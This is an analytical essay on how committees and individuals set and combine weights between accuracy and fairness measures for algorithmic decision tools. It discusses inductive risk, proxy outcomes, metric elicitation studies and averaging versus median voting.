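We can infer less about someone's values from a single choice than from a rule. Suppose someone chooses the bank's model A, with an accuracy of 0.70 and a gap of 0.15, over a rival with an accuracy of 0.699 and a gap of 0.03. If the utility of fairness is 1 minus the gap, this choice makes sense only if fairness gets less than 1% of the total weight. Choosing A over the bank's model B, by contrast, is compatible with any weight on fairness up to 25%.

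Ignoring fairness can do harm even when a fairer model would be just as accurate. Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, cites research by Emily Black and colleagues, who found that a given task almost always has several equally accurate models. These models can make their mistakes on different people. A team that put even a tiny weight on fairness would pick the fairest of them, but with a weight of zero it would take whichever model its software happened to produce.

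Implied weights describe what a team chose, which may differ from what its members care about. The members may never have looked at this difference, and might be appalled if they did. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) warns that organisations often leave the objective to the technologists who build a model, who sometimes choose whatever is technically convenient. For example, algorithms for allocating organ transplants have come to favour aims such as saving the most lives over other moral considerations, apparently without much public awareness. Such implied weights may not express anyone's considered values, but calculating them gives people something specific to defend or reject.

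### Whose interests does a measure serve?

In *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, Wong takes up Narayanan's suggestion, from a 2018 talk, that different fairness measures represent the interests of different people. Judges and parole officers care about predictive value because they want to know how often a flagged defendant will re-offend. They also want to be sure that race does not directly affect the prediction. Defendants worry about being wrongly flagged, and those from a minority group will want this to be no more likely for them than for others. Wong adds that members of the public who fear crime may object to a fairness measure that leads to the release of more dangerous defendants. They could call it unfair to be put at risk for the defendants' benefit.

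On this reading, a weight partly determines how much one party's interests count against another's. Wong concludes that choosing a measure is political, and criticises researchers who take a definition of fairness as given and treat the rest as engineering. His point complicates Kinney's formula, which describes the values of a single agent. A judge who sets weights for herself expresses her own values, but if her weights decide which tool the court buys, they also affect defendants who would have chosen different weights.

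However, the match between parties and measures is only rough. A judge may care a great deal about wrongful detention, and a defendant may also have been a victim of crime, so giving more weight to predictive value does not necessarily mean siding with judges.

### Deciding which mistakes to risk

In a related argument about errors, the philosopher Richard Rudner claimed that values enter science whenever a scientist accepts or rejects a hypothesis (*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, 1953). Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so the scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, she should demand stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of such mistakes inductive risk.

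A court that flags defendants faces this decision every time. Let F be the cost of flagging someone who would not re-offend and M the cost of missing someone who would, and suppose correct decisions cost nothing. The court then minimises its expected costs by flagging everyone whose risk is above

Cutoff = F ÷ (F + M)

The cutoff is 20% if a miss is four times as bad as a wrongful flag, and 80% if a wrongful flag is four times as bad as a miss. The formula can also be used to work out the weights that a cutoff implies. A court that flags people above 40% is treating a miss as one and a half times as bad as a wrongful flag, whether or not it has considered the question. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) makes the same general point, that decisions about thresholds entail value judgements because changing a system's settings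 changes the ratio of true to false positives.

Narayanan describes a survey on how people compare the harms of crime and jail. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers suggested that even a short jail stay does grave harm, so a court should detain only people who pose an extremely high risk of serious crime. They concluded that no existing risk tool can identify such people.

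A system could report only probabilities and let the judge set the cutoff. The judge is arguably the right person to make that value judgement, but others come earlier. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas examined studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which growths were malignant. Counting the doubtful growths as malignant risks needless regulation, while leaving them out risks harm to public health. Whoever builds a court's dataset makes a similar choice when deciding whether to count an arrest without a conviction as re-offending.

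Values also affect what people conclude from a score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict life outcomes whose scores suggested that such outcomes are hard to predict. Governments may miss the chance to make more effective and consistent interventions if people wrongly accept that conclusion, but may waste money on algorithms and harm the people those algorithms are meant to help if people wrongly reject it. How much evidence to require depends on which mistake would be worse.

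The arithmetic behind the score of −0.145 is the same for everyone, so inductive risk doesn't make the score a matter of opinion. But people who want to debate values need to look at how the score was produced as well as how much weight it should have.

### Measures that miss what people care about

Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, makes the more basic objection that a trade-off between two formal measures need not correspond directly to a conflict between two values. Many researchers and policymakers assume that it does. On their view, engineers should map the trade-off frontier and everyone else should argue about which point on it to choose. Fazelpour accepts the mathematics of the frontier but argues that giving up some measured accuracy can sometimes make decisions both more accurate and fairer.

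This can happen when the recorded outcome is a poor proxy for the one that matters, and is worse for some groups than for others. Fazelpour's example is health spending as a proxy for health need, the problem that arose with the hospital programme for patients with complex needs. Suppose a hospital serves two groups of 100 patients, each with 20 seriously ill people. All 20 in the first group have high medical costs, but only ten in the second do, because the other ten have had trouble getting care. The hospital can enrol either everyone with high costs or everyone who is seriously ill.

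| | Accuracy at predicting high costs | Accuracy at predicting illness | Gap in enrolment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrol the 30 patients with high costs | 100% | 95% | 10 points |
| Enrol the 40 patients who are ill | 95% | 100% | 0 points |

A committee that saw only the first and last columns would think that closing the gap lowers accuracy by five points, although it raises accuracy by five points when accuracy is judged by illness. Someone who valued accuracy above everything else might put all the weight on the accuracy measure and end up with the policy that is less accurate by that standard.

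Cofone relies mainly on this kind of case when he calls the trade-off between fairness and accuracy a myth. A hiring model may predict how similar applicants are to past hires, when the company wants to know who would do the job well. A crime score predicts arrest, when the court wants to know who will re-offend. He cites a meta-analysis that found police consistently more likely to arrest Black suspects than white ones. A correction for race that makes the score worse at predicting arrests may therefore make it better at predicting crimes. As Cofone acknowledges, it could also correct too much or too little. This is hard to check without a record of actual re-offending.

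Better data might not remove the whole conflict. Green (2022) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that biased policing does not fully explain the difference in re-offending rates between Black and white defendants. He attributes the rest to past and present discrimination, which has left more Black people in conditions that lead to crime. If he is right, a court with perfect data on re-offending would still find unequal base rates and could not equalise every measure.

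Cofone accepts that a trade-off can exist, but only if three conditions hold:

- The fairness measure does not itself require accuracy.
- The recorded outcome closely tracks the outcome that matters.
- The record is not biased.

He thinks detecting skin cancer from photographs could meet all of them. Biopsies reliably show who has cancer, and melanoma is more common among people with lighter skin. Enforcing demographic parity would therefore cause needless biopsies or missed cancers.

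Cofone's first condition is too strict. Measures such as equalized odds can conflict with accuracy, although Cofone says they cannot because they compare error rates. They only require the error rates to be equal across groups, however high they are. Suppose one tool has false positive and false negative rates of 30% in both groups, while another has rates of 10% in one group and 20% in the other. The second is more accurate for both groups, but only the first satisfies equalized odds. A court with only these two options would have to trade accuracy against equalized odds even if its data were perfect.

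### What happens after the prediction

Most of these systems advise people who make the final decision, so the accuracy of the whole process matters more than the algorithm's. Fazelpour gives an example with two equally common types of case. The numbers are losses, so lower is better.

| | First type | Second type | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Algorithm 2 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
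| Human expert | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Expert with algorithm 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.475 |
| Expert with algorithm 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Algorithm 1 is more accurate by itself, but the expert does better with algorithm 2. Each case goes to the expert or the algorithm, depending on which handles that type better, so algorithm 2's weakness on the second type doesn't matter. An organisation that put all its weight on the algorithm's own accuracy would choose the wrong algorithm to pair with the expert.

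This result depends on the team assigning cases correctly. If the team assigned them at random, the average loss would be 0.55 with algorithm 1 and 0.575 with algorithm 2. If its success rate is the same for both types of case, the team has to assign more than 75% of cases correctly for algorithm 2 to be the better choice. The organisation would therefore need to know how its staff use the tool to choose between the algorithms.

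Fairness can also change once people act on a prediction. According to Narayanan, Stevenson found that a risk tool in Kentucky benefited white defendants more than Black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban areas. Within any one county, release rates rose by similar amounts for Black and white defendants. An audit of the tool's scores alone would not have revealed this disparity.

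### Effects over time

A lender that wants equal approval rates may have to approve people who are unlikely to repay. As Fazelpour points out, their defaults can damage their credit scores and other opportunities, so a policy that improves the fairness score this year can widen the gap between groups later. Pursuing fairness can also have long-term benefits. Research on workplace diversity suggests that moving towards demographic parity may hurt performance in a very uniform team but improve it in a team that is already fairly diverse. A firm that accepted a loss at first could end up with a team more diverse and better at its work.

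The time period matters for crime prediction too. Green cites research finding that pretrial detention makes defendants less likely to commit crimes in the short term but more likely to do so later, with no net effect on future crime. A court that weights accuracy heavily to prevent crime might therefore achieve only a temporary reduction.

### How a weight combines values and beliefs

These cases change what a weight can tell us about someone. People often care about a measure because of its effects, and then

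Weight on a measure = value of an outcome × how much one point on the measure changes that outcome

If the measure affects several outcomes, the products are added together. Suppose two members of a court's committee agree on how bad an undeserved day in jail is. One believes that narrowing the gap in false positive rates by a point would prevent 50 such days a year, because judges follow the tool closely. The other believes it would prevent ten, because judges often ignore it. The first should give the gap five times as much weight as the second does, although they have the same values. A study of how closely judges follow the tool might resolve their disagreement, but arguing about fairness won't.

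Equal weights can hide a disagreement in the same way. A third member might care five times as much as the first about each undeserved day but think that a point saves only ten days, and so choose the same weight. Once they saw the study, their weights would differ.

A person can also value equal error rates for their own sake, as a matter of equal treatment, and that part of her weight does not depend on predictions about consequences. Kinney's description fits such a person best. For most people the weights probably express both values and factual beliefs, and a committee that wants to debate only values has to separate the two first.

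### Should people be judging the algorithm at all?

Green doubts that better measures would be enough. He calls the usual approach formal algorithmic fairness because it covers only how people are treated at the moment of a decision. If discrimination leads Black defendants to re-offend more often, and courts jail everyone a risk tool flags, even a perfectly accurate tool would send a larger share of Black defendants to jail. The tool could get the best possible score for calibration and equalized odds, whatever their weights, and a court relying on those scores could still miss the problem.

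Green's alternative, substantive algorithmic fairness, starts by asking whether the differences between groups reflect a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If so, reformers can reduce the differences, for example through better access to education and housing. They can also make the decision less harmful. Green reports that several jurisdictions stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies without a rise in re-offending. He would ask whether an algorithm could help only after considering such reforms.

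Although Green calls this an escape from the impossibility of fairness, the theorem still applies to any court that sorts people from groups with different base rates. The stakes, however, may be much lower. If being flagged by COMPAS added a week in jail instead of a year, Black defendants who would not re-offend would spend an average of about a day and a half longer in jail than their white counterparts, rather than about two and a half months longer.

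Narayanan goes further and argues that treating fairness as a statistical property of an algorithm is effectively a category error. In his view, fairness is a property of the whole organisation that makes the decision, including its staff, rules and appeals process. He points to hiring tools that pass audits for bias although there is little evidence that they work. Journalists found that one tool, which rates videos of applicants, scored the same video much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. A tool that rated applicants at random would, on average, have equal error rates for every group, but it would still be an insulting way to choose staff.

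Narayanan is right that a good fairness score can coexist with an unjust process, but "category error" overstates the case. The algorithm is one cause of what happens to people, and replacing it can change the outcome. He himself mentions that Amazon scrapped a CV-screening tool after finding that it was biased by gender.

### What this adds to the agenda

None of these critics shows that people can avoid weighing one thing against another. Cofone replaces the trade-off with "competing choices about which metrics to accept and whose interests to prioritize". Green says that his approach does not remove all normative conflict, because justice can clash with liberty, loyalty and other values. Fazelpour notes that letting more people take part in and contest decisions can improve those decisions but also delay them.

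Choosing a proxy can require a compromise too. In Cofone's example, a company could train a hiring model on its past hires for one job or on all its past hires, which would provide more data but make it less relevant. Institutions face similar choices about money. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that a welfare programme can sometimes do more good by spending part of its budget on helping more people, even if its model then becomes slightly worse at finding the neediest.

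A weighted sum can help with many of these choices if the options are whole policies and the measures describe their results, such as days in jail or crimes committed. But people cannot use it to choose the ground truth. Kinney says his formula can compare the value of one algorithm under different ground truths. But if arrests are easier to predict than crimes, the algorithm will get a higher accuracy score when arrests are the ground truth, and that is no reason to choose arrests. People have to decide which outcome matters before they compare the totals.

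A deliberation about weights therefore needs to cover several other questions:

- Which outcome do people care about, and does the recorded one track it equally well in every group?
- Who acts on the prediction, and what happens to the people it flags?
- Which other policies are available, including ones without an algorithm?
- How much of one result would people give up for a given gain in another?

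They may not be able to answer these questions in order. Narayanan draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials can state how much they value freedom against security only by choosing between particular policies. People may discover what they care about only when they see what a model would do, and may then want to change the outcome it predicts. For this reason, Narayanan suggests combining discussion of values with building and testing models.

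A committee may also lack the authority to change much. A court choosing between two risk tools cannot reform housing policy, but it still needs weights. It should record which proxy, cutoff and consequences of being flagged it assumed, because the right weights depend on them. If the court later cuts the extra time in jail from a year to a week, a member who cares about the false positive gap only because of the days people lose should reduce the gap's weight to about a fiftieth of its earlier value.

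## How can one person work out their own weights?

A member of a court's committee may know which outcome a tool predicts and what happens to the people it flags, and still not know how to weight its scores for accuracy and fairness. Few people have already decided how much accuracy they would give up for more fairness. They can work this out by reasoning, or they can answer simpler questions and let someone else calculate the weights.

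### Reflective equilibrium

Rawls described a way of reasoning that he called reflective equilibrium. A person starts with a general principle and compares what it implies for particular cases with her own judgements of them. Where the principle and a judgement conflict, she changes whichever she is less sure of, and she repeats this until they fit. Rawls wanted her to rely on considered judgements, so she should ignore any that she makes hesitantly, when upset, or when she stands to gain.

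For someone setting weights, the principle is a provisional set of weights, and the cases are choices between systems. Suppose a manager at the bank starts with the earlier weights of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on fairness (1 minus the gap), which favour model A (accuracy 0.70, gap 0.15) over model B (accuracy 0.66, gap 0.03). She then pictures explaining a 15-point gap to applicants from the worse-treated group and decides she would rather use B. Under her weights, the gap must narrow by four points for each point of accuracy lost, but B narrows it by only three. If she keeps this judgement, she has to lower her requirement to three points or less.

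Another case may stop her from lowering accuracy's weight too far. Model C has an accuracy of 0.65 and a gap of 0.01. Compared with B, it makes 100 more mistakes among 10,000 applicants and narrows the gap by two points. If she thinks the narrower gap doesn't justify the extra mistakes, she must require a reduction of more than two points for each point of accuracy lost. Together, the two judgements put accuracy's weight between 0.67 and 0.75.

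Then she may come across a case that doesn't fit. Suppose she would also choose a model with an accuracy of 0.60 and a gap of 0.03 over one with an accuracy of 0.64 and a gap of 0.10. She would then be giving up one point of accuracy for every 1.75 points by which the gap shrinks, which contradicts her verdict on model C. She could give up one of the judgements. Or she might realise that narrowing a wide gap matters more to her than narrowing a small one, in which case she should keep the judgements and make her utility function for fairness curved. A fact can also undermine a judgement. If the worse-treated group in the test data had only 20 people, a 15-point gap could reflect the results of just three of them, and her objection to model A would be much weaker.

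For this process, a person needs real systems to compare. In *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech*, Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues show how to produce them for detecting toxic posts. They mention a model that correctly classified 90.4% of posts by white authors and 84.5% of posts by African American authors. Their method produces models all along the frontier of trade-offs between fairness and accuracy, so a person can see how much overall accuracy she would lose by narrowing that gap before she settles on her weights.

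An old objection to reflective equilibrium is that making prejudices consistent does not make them any better. Rawls answered that a person should also test her view against rival moral theories, such as the argument for putting the worst-off first. That helps, but two careful people could still settle on different weights. A person can use reflective equilibrium to find out what she thinks on reflection, but not to show that she is right.

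### Deliberation within

The manager's judgements so far are all her own, and the people affected might see the cases differently. Goodin (2003), in *Democratic Deliberation Within*, argues that deliberation has an "internal-reflective" side as well as an "external-collective" one. Millions of people cannot all discuss a policy face to face, so he would have each person do much of the deliberating in their own head. He suggests that people imagine themselves in the position of others they have met or read about, and ask what those others would say about the proposal.

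The American philosopher John Dewey similarly thought of moral deliberation as a "dramatic rehearsal", in which a person pauses before acting and imagines how each option would turn out (Ralston, 2010, *Dewey and Goodin on the Value of Monological Deliberation*). A judge setting a weight on the gap in false positive rates could imagine a year of using each tool. She might picture a defendant who would never have re-offended but loses his job while in jail, and a shopkeeper robbed by someone the tool rated low risk. Imagining either person might lead her to notice a measure she had left off her list.

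Some evidence suggests that people change their minds this way. Goodin and Niemeyer, in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, studied a citizens' jury on an Australian environmental issue. The jurors' attitudes changed more while they were taking in information than during the formal discussion afterwards. This was only one jury, and its information phase combined private reflection with new facts, so it is hard to tell which changed the jurors' minds. Imagination also depends on what a person knows. A judge who has never spoken to anyone held before trial may imagine detention badly, which is a reason to start with testimony from people who have been detained.

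### Ways of asking

Elicitation means finding out a person's weights by asking structured questions. The table gives one example of each of four methods, and most of the examples use the bank's models.

| Method | Question | Answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | How would you divide 100 points between accuracy and fairness? | 80 and 20 | Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 |
| Swing weighting | A model has an accuracy of 0.66 and a gap of 0.15. Would you rather raise the accuracy to 0.70 or cut the gap to 0.03? If that change is worth 100, what is the other worth? | Cut the gap; 80 | Weights of 0.56 on fairness and 0.44 on accuracy |
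| Pairwise comparison of measures | How many times as important is accuracy as the gap in false positive rates? And that gap as the gap in false negative rates? | Three times; twice | Weights of 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11 |
| Choosing between two classifiers | Would you use model A or model B? | B | One point of accuracy is worth at most three points of gap |

Direct rating is quick, but it leaves the scales unstated, as does comparing measures in pairs. Comparing pairs at least allows a check for consistency, since someone who gives the answers in the table should also say that accuracy is six times as important as the gap in false negative rates.

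Swing weighting builds the range of each measure into the question. In the example, four points of accuracy are worth 80 and twelve points of gap are worth 100, so one point of accuracy is worth 2.4 points of gap. This agrees with the manager's first two judgements. Accuracy's weight is now 0.44 instead of about 0.7 because the scales are different.

Choosing between classifiers (systems that sort people into categories) is the easiest method for people, since they never have to state a number. But each choice only gives a limit on the exchange rate between the measures, so finding the rate takes a series of choices.

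### Recovering weights from choices

Metric elicitation automates that series of choices. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, ran what they describe as its first test with people, using a model that estimates the probability that a tumour is malignant. They assumed that each person values a system at

a × TN + (1 − a) × TP

where TN is the share of all patients whom the system correctly clears, and TP is the share whom it correctly diagnoses with cancer. For someone with these values, the best policy is to diagnose cancer whenever its probability is at least a. Finding her weight therefore amounts to finding her favourite cutoff.

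The program started with cutoffs of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and showed the results of neighbouring cutoffs side by side, per 100 patients. After four comparisons, it could discard half of the range. If a person liked 0.25 best, for instance, it kept the range from 0 to 0.5 and divided it again. Five rounds narrowed the range to less than 0.05.

The ten participants, all in their twenties, gave true positives a weight of between 0.64 and 0.97, which means they considered a missed cancer between about 1.8 and 31 times as bad as a false alarm. Ali and colleagues then showed each person 15 more pairs, and the recovered weights predicted at least 87% of the choices for nine people and 73% for the tenth. When the researchers asked directly how many times worse a missed cancer was, nobody could answer with full confidence. These results are encouraging, but the study didn't compare the recovered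 weights with a simpler method. A crude rule such as "prefer fewer missed cancers" might have predicted many of the same choices.

This test did not include fairness. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, had already designed a procedure that does. For yes-or-no predictions about two groups, it assumes that a person wants to minimise

Cost = (1 − λ)(a₁ × FPR + a₂ × FNR) + λ(b₁ × FPR gap + b₂ × FNR gap)

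Here FPR and FNR are the overall error rates, each gap is the size of the difference between the groups, and λ is the importance of fairness relative to accuracy. The difficulty is that most choices between systems involve errors and gaps at once. The procedure gets around this by choosing pairs of systems that separate them:

- **The weights on errors (a₁ and a₂).** Each system has the same error rates in both groups. One might have a false positive rate of 35% and a false negative rate of 40%, and the other the reverse. There are no gaps, so only the errors can affect the choice.
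- **The weights on gaps (b₁ and b₂).** For one group, the system flags nobody, which gives that group a false positive rate of 0% and a false negative rate of 100%. The options differ only in how they treat the other group. It is always clear which group has the higher rate, so each gap is a simple subtraction. The procedure repeats this with a system that flags everyone in one group, then removes the effect of the error weights it already knows.
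- **The balance between them (λ).** One group gets predictions no better than coin tosses, with both error rates at 50%, and the other group's error rates are at least that high. A search like the one for the cancer cutoff then finds λ.

Hiranandani and colleagues prove that this recovers the weights to within a bounded error. The number of questions grows in proportion to the number of unknown weights, and doubling the precision of the search adds only a fixed number of questions for each weight. The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

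- The person's preferences really do follow the formula, with no negative weights.
- She gives some weight to each kind of error, and to both accuracy and fairness.
- She answers correctly except when two systems have nearly the same cost.
- In each group, the available data say something about the outcome.

If the margin within which she may answer wrongly quadruples, the part of the error bound that comes from wrong answers doubles.

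Hiranandani and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated respondents, 100 for each combination of two to five groups and two to five possible outcomes, and recovered weights close to the true ones. A real person could tire before finishing, since by their formulas the simplest case took hundreds of comparisons, and the case with five groups and five outcomes took tens of thousands. Settling for less precision would reduce the number of questions, and they note that the procedure also needs fewer if every pair of groups has the same weights.

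The choice of systems is a more serious problem for human respondents. To find λ, a person has to compare systems no court would buy, because they are no better than a coin toss for anyone. In the simulations, even the questions about errors used systems with error rates between 30% and 70%. If the formula is exactly right, this doesn't matter, because the exchange rate is the same everywhere. But someone who cares more about wide gaps than narrow ones, like the bank manager, has no single exchange rate, so her answers about terrible systems could be a poor guide to what she wants from good ones. Hiranandani and colleagues acknowledge that the formula may not match people's preferences, and leave open who should answer the questions.

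### Does the question create the preference?

Metric elicitation assumes that a person's weights exist before the first question, which psychologists have doubted for decades. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the likelier bet but demanded a higher price to sell the other. A common explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize. On this view, people partly construct their preferences as they answer, so a different question can produce a different preference.

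Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026), in *Utility on the brain*, found something similar with fairness measures. In a Zurich laboratory, they asked 109 people with science and engineering backgrounds to judge a system that allocates job coaching to Black and white job seekers. About half chose one of four fairness measures directly. The others arrived at a measure by answering two questions: who benefits from coaching, and whether to compare all job seekers or only those whom coaching would get into work.

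| What should be equal between the groups | Unguided choices | Guided choices | Guided choices if made at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 19 | 6 | 9 |
| Share of people who get coaching (demographic parity) | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| Share of those coaching would help who get it (equal opportunity) | 17 | 31 | 28 |
| Share of all job seekers who get coaching and find work | 4 | 10 | 9 |

Kandul and colleagues argue that the guidance helps people make more informed decisions. It clearly changed their choices, but the last column suggests that people may have answered the questions at random. Three of the six possible combinations of answers led to equal opportunity, so random answers would have produced that result half the time. The guided choices were statistically indistinguishable from that pattern. Kandul and colleagues note that strong preferences could produce the same pattern if they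 happened to be evenly spread. Either way, a committee that used these questions would probably favour equal opportunity partly because of the questionnaire's design.

People can also answer the same question differently at different times. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They repeated six of the cases in every session, changing only the order in which the patients and their details appeared. One study had 30 participants and another had 82.

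In one hard case from the larger study, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and had two elderly dependents, while the second would gain 20 years, had one dependent and had waited longer. About 63% of the answers favoured the first patient. On average, people gave a different answer from their usual one about 14% of the time, compared with about half the time for someone tossing a coin. In easy cases, where almost everyone agreed, they did so 1% of the time or less. Across both studies, the rate for hard cases was about 10% to 18%, and people were less consistent on cases they found difficult or took longer over.

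This partly supports the assumption that people answer wrongly only when two options are close. It also suggests that the margin within which they make these mistakes may be wide, and the choices that determine a weight precisely are usually close ones. If a search halves the range of possible weights each time, an early mistake can permanently rule out the person's true weight. A person who wavers may not have a single weight, in which case a range would describe her better.

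### What people did in three studies

*I think this is fair* reports a study in which people without AI expertise assessed the fairness of a credit-rating model. The researchers recruited 30 people for individual sessions of nearly two hours. They analysed 26 people's answers and excluded four who judged which information the model should use rather than its results. The participants chose which facts about applicants, such as age or gender, mattered for fairness, and ranked them. They then picked a fairness measure for each, said how much unfairness they would accept, and could change their ranking.

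Ten of the 26 participants changed it, mostly by moving one item. Twenty used different measures for different facts, so a single weight on "fairness" would misrepresent most of the group. One participant wanted equal opportunity for foreign workers but, for credit history, wanted similar applicants to get similar results. The most popular measure was whether a person's result would stay the same if only the fact in question were different. Nobody chose demographic parity.

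They were also strict. For the most common pairings of a fact and a measure, they accepted an average unfairness of about 3% to 6%, compared with the 10% or 20% that experts often allow. Each average comes from only a handful of people. More importantly, they answered without being told how a stricter limit would affect accuracy. Someone who says she will accept no more than 3% may change her mind on learning that it means hundreds of extra mistakes, so these thresholds don't show how much accuracy people would give up for fairness.

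A much larger survey did make people choose, and most of them chose accuracy. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 777 people in the United States for *People can change, and patterns can be broken*. Each person saw one of four scenarios and one of two sets of trade-offs, so the percentages below come from much smaller groups. For prison sentencing, 80% of respondents chose accuracy, compared with 78% for medical insurance, 75% for mortgages and 68% for hiring. The differences between scenarios were not statistically significant.

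The survey asked about bias in favour of brunettes, so its results do not show that most Americans put little weight on racial or sexual equality. Its scale ran from a system that strongly favoured brunettes but was otherwise correct to one that did not favour them but was "highly incorrect". Hair colour has no history of discrimination comparable to that of race or sex, and Bosri and colleagues deliberately wrote "favor" to avoid negative connotations. Some respondents said that favouring one group was better than marginalising another, although the two can have the same effect. Bosri and colleagues accept that other wording might have produced different answers.

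Many respondents also rejected the survey's distinction between accuracy and fairness. They called inaccurate results unfair, since a low-risk customer might pay too much, and they called biased results inaccurate. Someone who chose accuracy because she considered inaccurate results unfair was not ranking it above fairness as she understood it. The options also gave no numbers, so nobody can work out how much accuracy a respondent would have given up for a given reduction in bias. Fairness did not always come last, since 76% of respondents to the hiring scenario put it ahead of concealing whose data had trained the system.

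Neither study shows whether people understood what they were weighing. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested this with 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. Participants used a dashboard that scored a job-matching system on four fairness measures and combined the scores into a weighted sum. They could set the weights with sliders, a form of direct rating.

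Forty-two of the 70 people correctly identified the group that the system treated worst. But on a test of how the measures and the weighted score worked, the median result was 39.6% before they used the dashboard for the tasks and 43.2% afterwards. Among the measures of understanding and engagement, only time spent on the tasks significantly predicted who identified the worst-treated group. People's confidence was closely related to how familiar they already were with fairness measures, and only weakly related to their test results. The human resources employees did no better than the job seekers.

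The participants spent only about 17 minutes on the tasks, and the test was deliberately hard, so they might have learned more with practice. Still, nearly three quarters of the marks depended on understanding the weighted score, which people need to understand before they set the weights. Verheyden and colleagues suggest putting short comprehension questions into such tools, such as whether the overall score would rise or fall if one group's results got worse. Passing these questions seems a sensible condition for using anyone's slider settings, because people can set the sliders confidently without understanding what they do.

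### From answers to considered weights

A person's answer to one of these questions is evidence of what she prefers on a certain day, given a certain description of the options. It is better evidence of her considered weights if she understands the measures, knows what she would give up by choosing each option, and gives much the same answer to a differently worded question a week later. She should also see which systems her weights would select, and still accept them after imagining what the people affected would say. None of the three studies met all these conditions, so they are better evidence of people's starting points than of their considered weights.

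Even a careful person may end up with a range of weights. Suppose the bank manager's choices imply that one point of accuracy is worth between two and three points of gap, and her choices a week later imply between 1.5 and 2.5. If she has no reason to trust either session more, she should keep the whole range, from 1.5 to 3. She can then choose model B over model A, because B narrows the gap by three points for each point of accuracy lost. But she can't yet choose between B and model C, where the trade is two points of gap for each point of accuracy, which falls inside her range. She can think longer about that choice, or tell her colleagues that she is undecided and listen to their reasons.

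## How can the weights of several people be combined into one set?

The bank manager's colleagues have also thought about the models, and some will have chosen different weights. More thinking may narrow the differences without removing them, and the bank can use only one model. Its staff could average their weights, take the median, vote on the models themselves, or bargain. If they use averages or medians, they first have to agree on the scales of the measures, because the same weight gives different exchange rates on different scales.

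### Averages, medians and votes

Suppose Ruth, Sam and Tess sit on a hospital board that is choosing between two diagnostic models. On the scales they have agreed on, model A leads by 0.09 on accuracy and model B leads by 0.11 on fairness. Each person divides a total weight of 1 between the two measures, so model A scores higher for anyone who gives accuracy more than 0.55. Ruth gives it 0.9, Sam 0.6 and Tess 0.

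| Rule | Result | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mean weight on accuracy | 0.5 | B |
| Median weight on accuracy | 0.6 | A |
| Majority vote between the models | 2 to 1 | A |

The median and the vote agree when there are only two measures and an odd number of voters. For any two models, a single cutoff in the weight on accuracy separates the voters who prefer the more accurate model from those who prefer the other, so the median voter is always in the majority.

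The mean also reflects how strongly people feel. By their own weights, Ruth gains 0.07 if the board picks A instead of B, Sam gains 0.01 and Tess loses 0.11. Tess's loss exceeds the combined gains by 0.03, so the mean favours B. Majority voting would pick A, with Sam casting the deciding vote even though he hardly minds which model wins.

But this sensitivity also rewards exaggeration. Suppose Tess's true weight on accuracy is 0.3. If she reports it honestly, the mean is 0.6 and the board picks A. If she reports 0.0, the mean falls to 0.5 and the board picks B, which she prefers. The median is 0.6 either way, so she would gain nothing by exaggerating if the board used the median.

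### What happens when everyone exaggerates

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed other researchers' proposal to estimate each person's moral weights from their choices in crash dilemmas and program self-driving cars with the mean. The proposal grew out of the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash.

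To test this, Feffer and colleagues imagined a majority and a minority, each united in its views. They treated a set of weights as an arrow whose direction determines how a person ranks any two options. In their model, the minority wins less than its share of disputed choices even if everyone is honest. A minority of 30% wins about 26% of them if the two groups' arrows are at right angles, and only about 13% if the arrows are 150 degrees apart. The arrows can be more than 90 degrees apart only if someone gives a measure a negative weight, so the shortfall should be modest among people who all want both accuracy and fairness.

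Strategic reporting is worse for the minority. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average match the majority's true weights. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute once neither side can gain by changing its report. The members of each side don't have to conspire, as long as they know the groups' sizes and which way the average leans.

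Suppose 70 people out of 100 want accuracy to have a weight of 0.6 and the other 30 want it to have a weight of 0. If everyone reports honestly, the mean is 0.42. If the 70 report 0.86 instead, the mean rises to about 0.6, and the 30 can't lower it because they are already reporting 0. Limiting weights to between 0 and 1 gives some protection against this exaggeration, which Feffer and colleagues' model lacks. If the 70 wanted 0.8, even reporting 1 would raise the mean only to 0.7.

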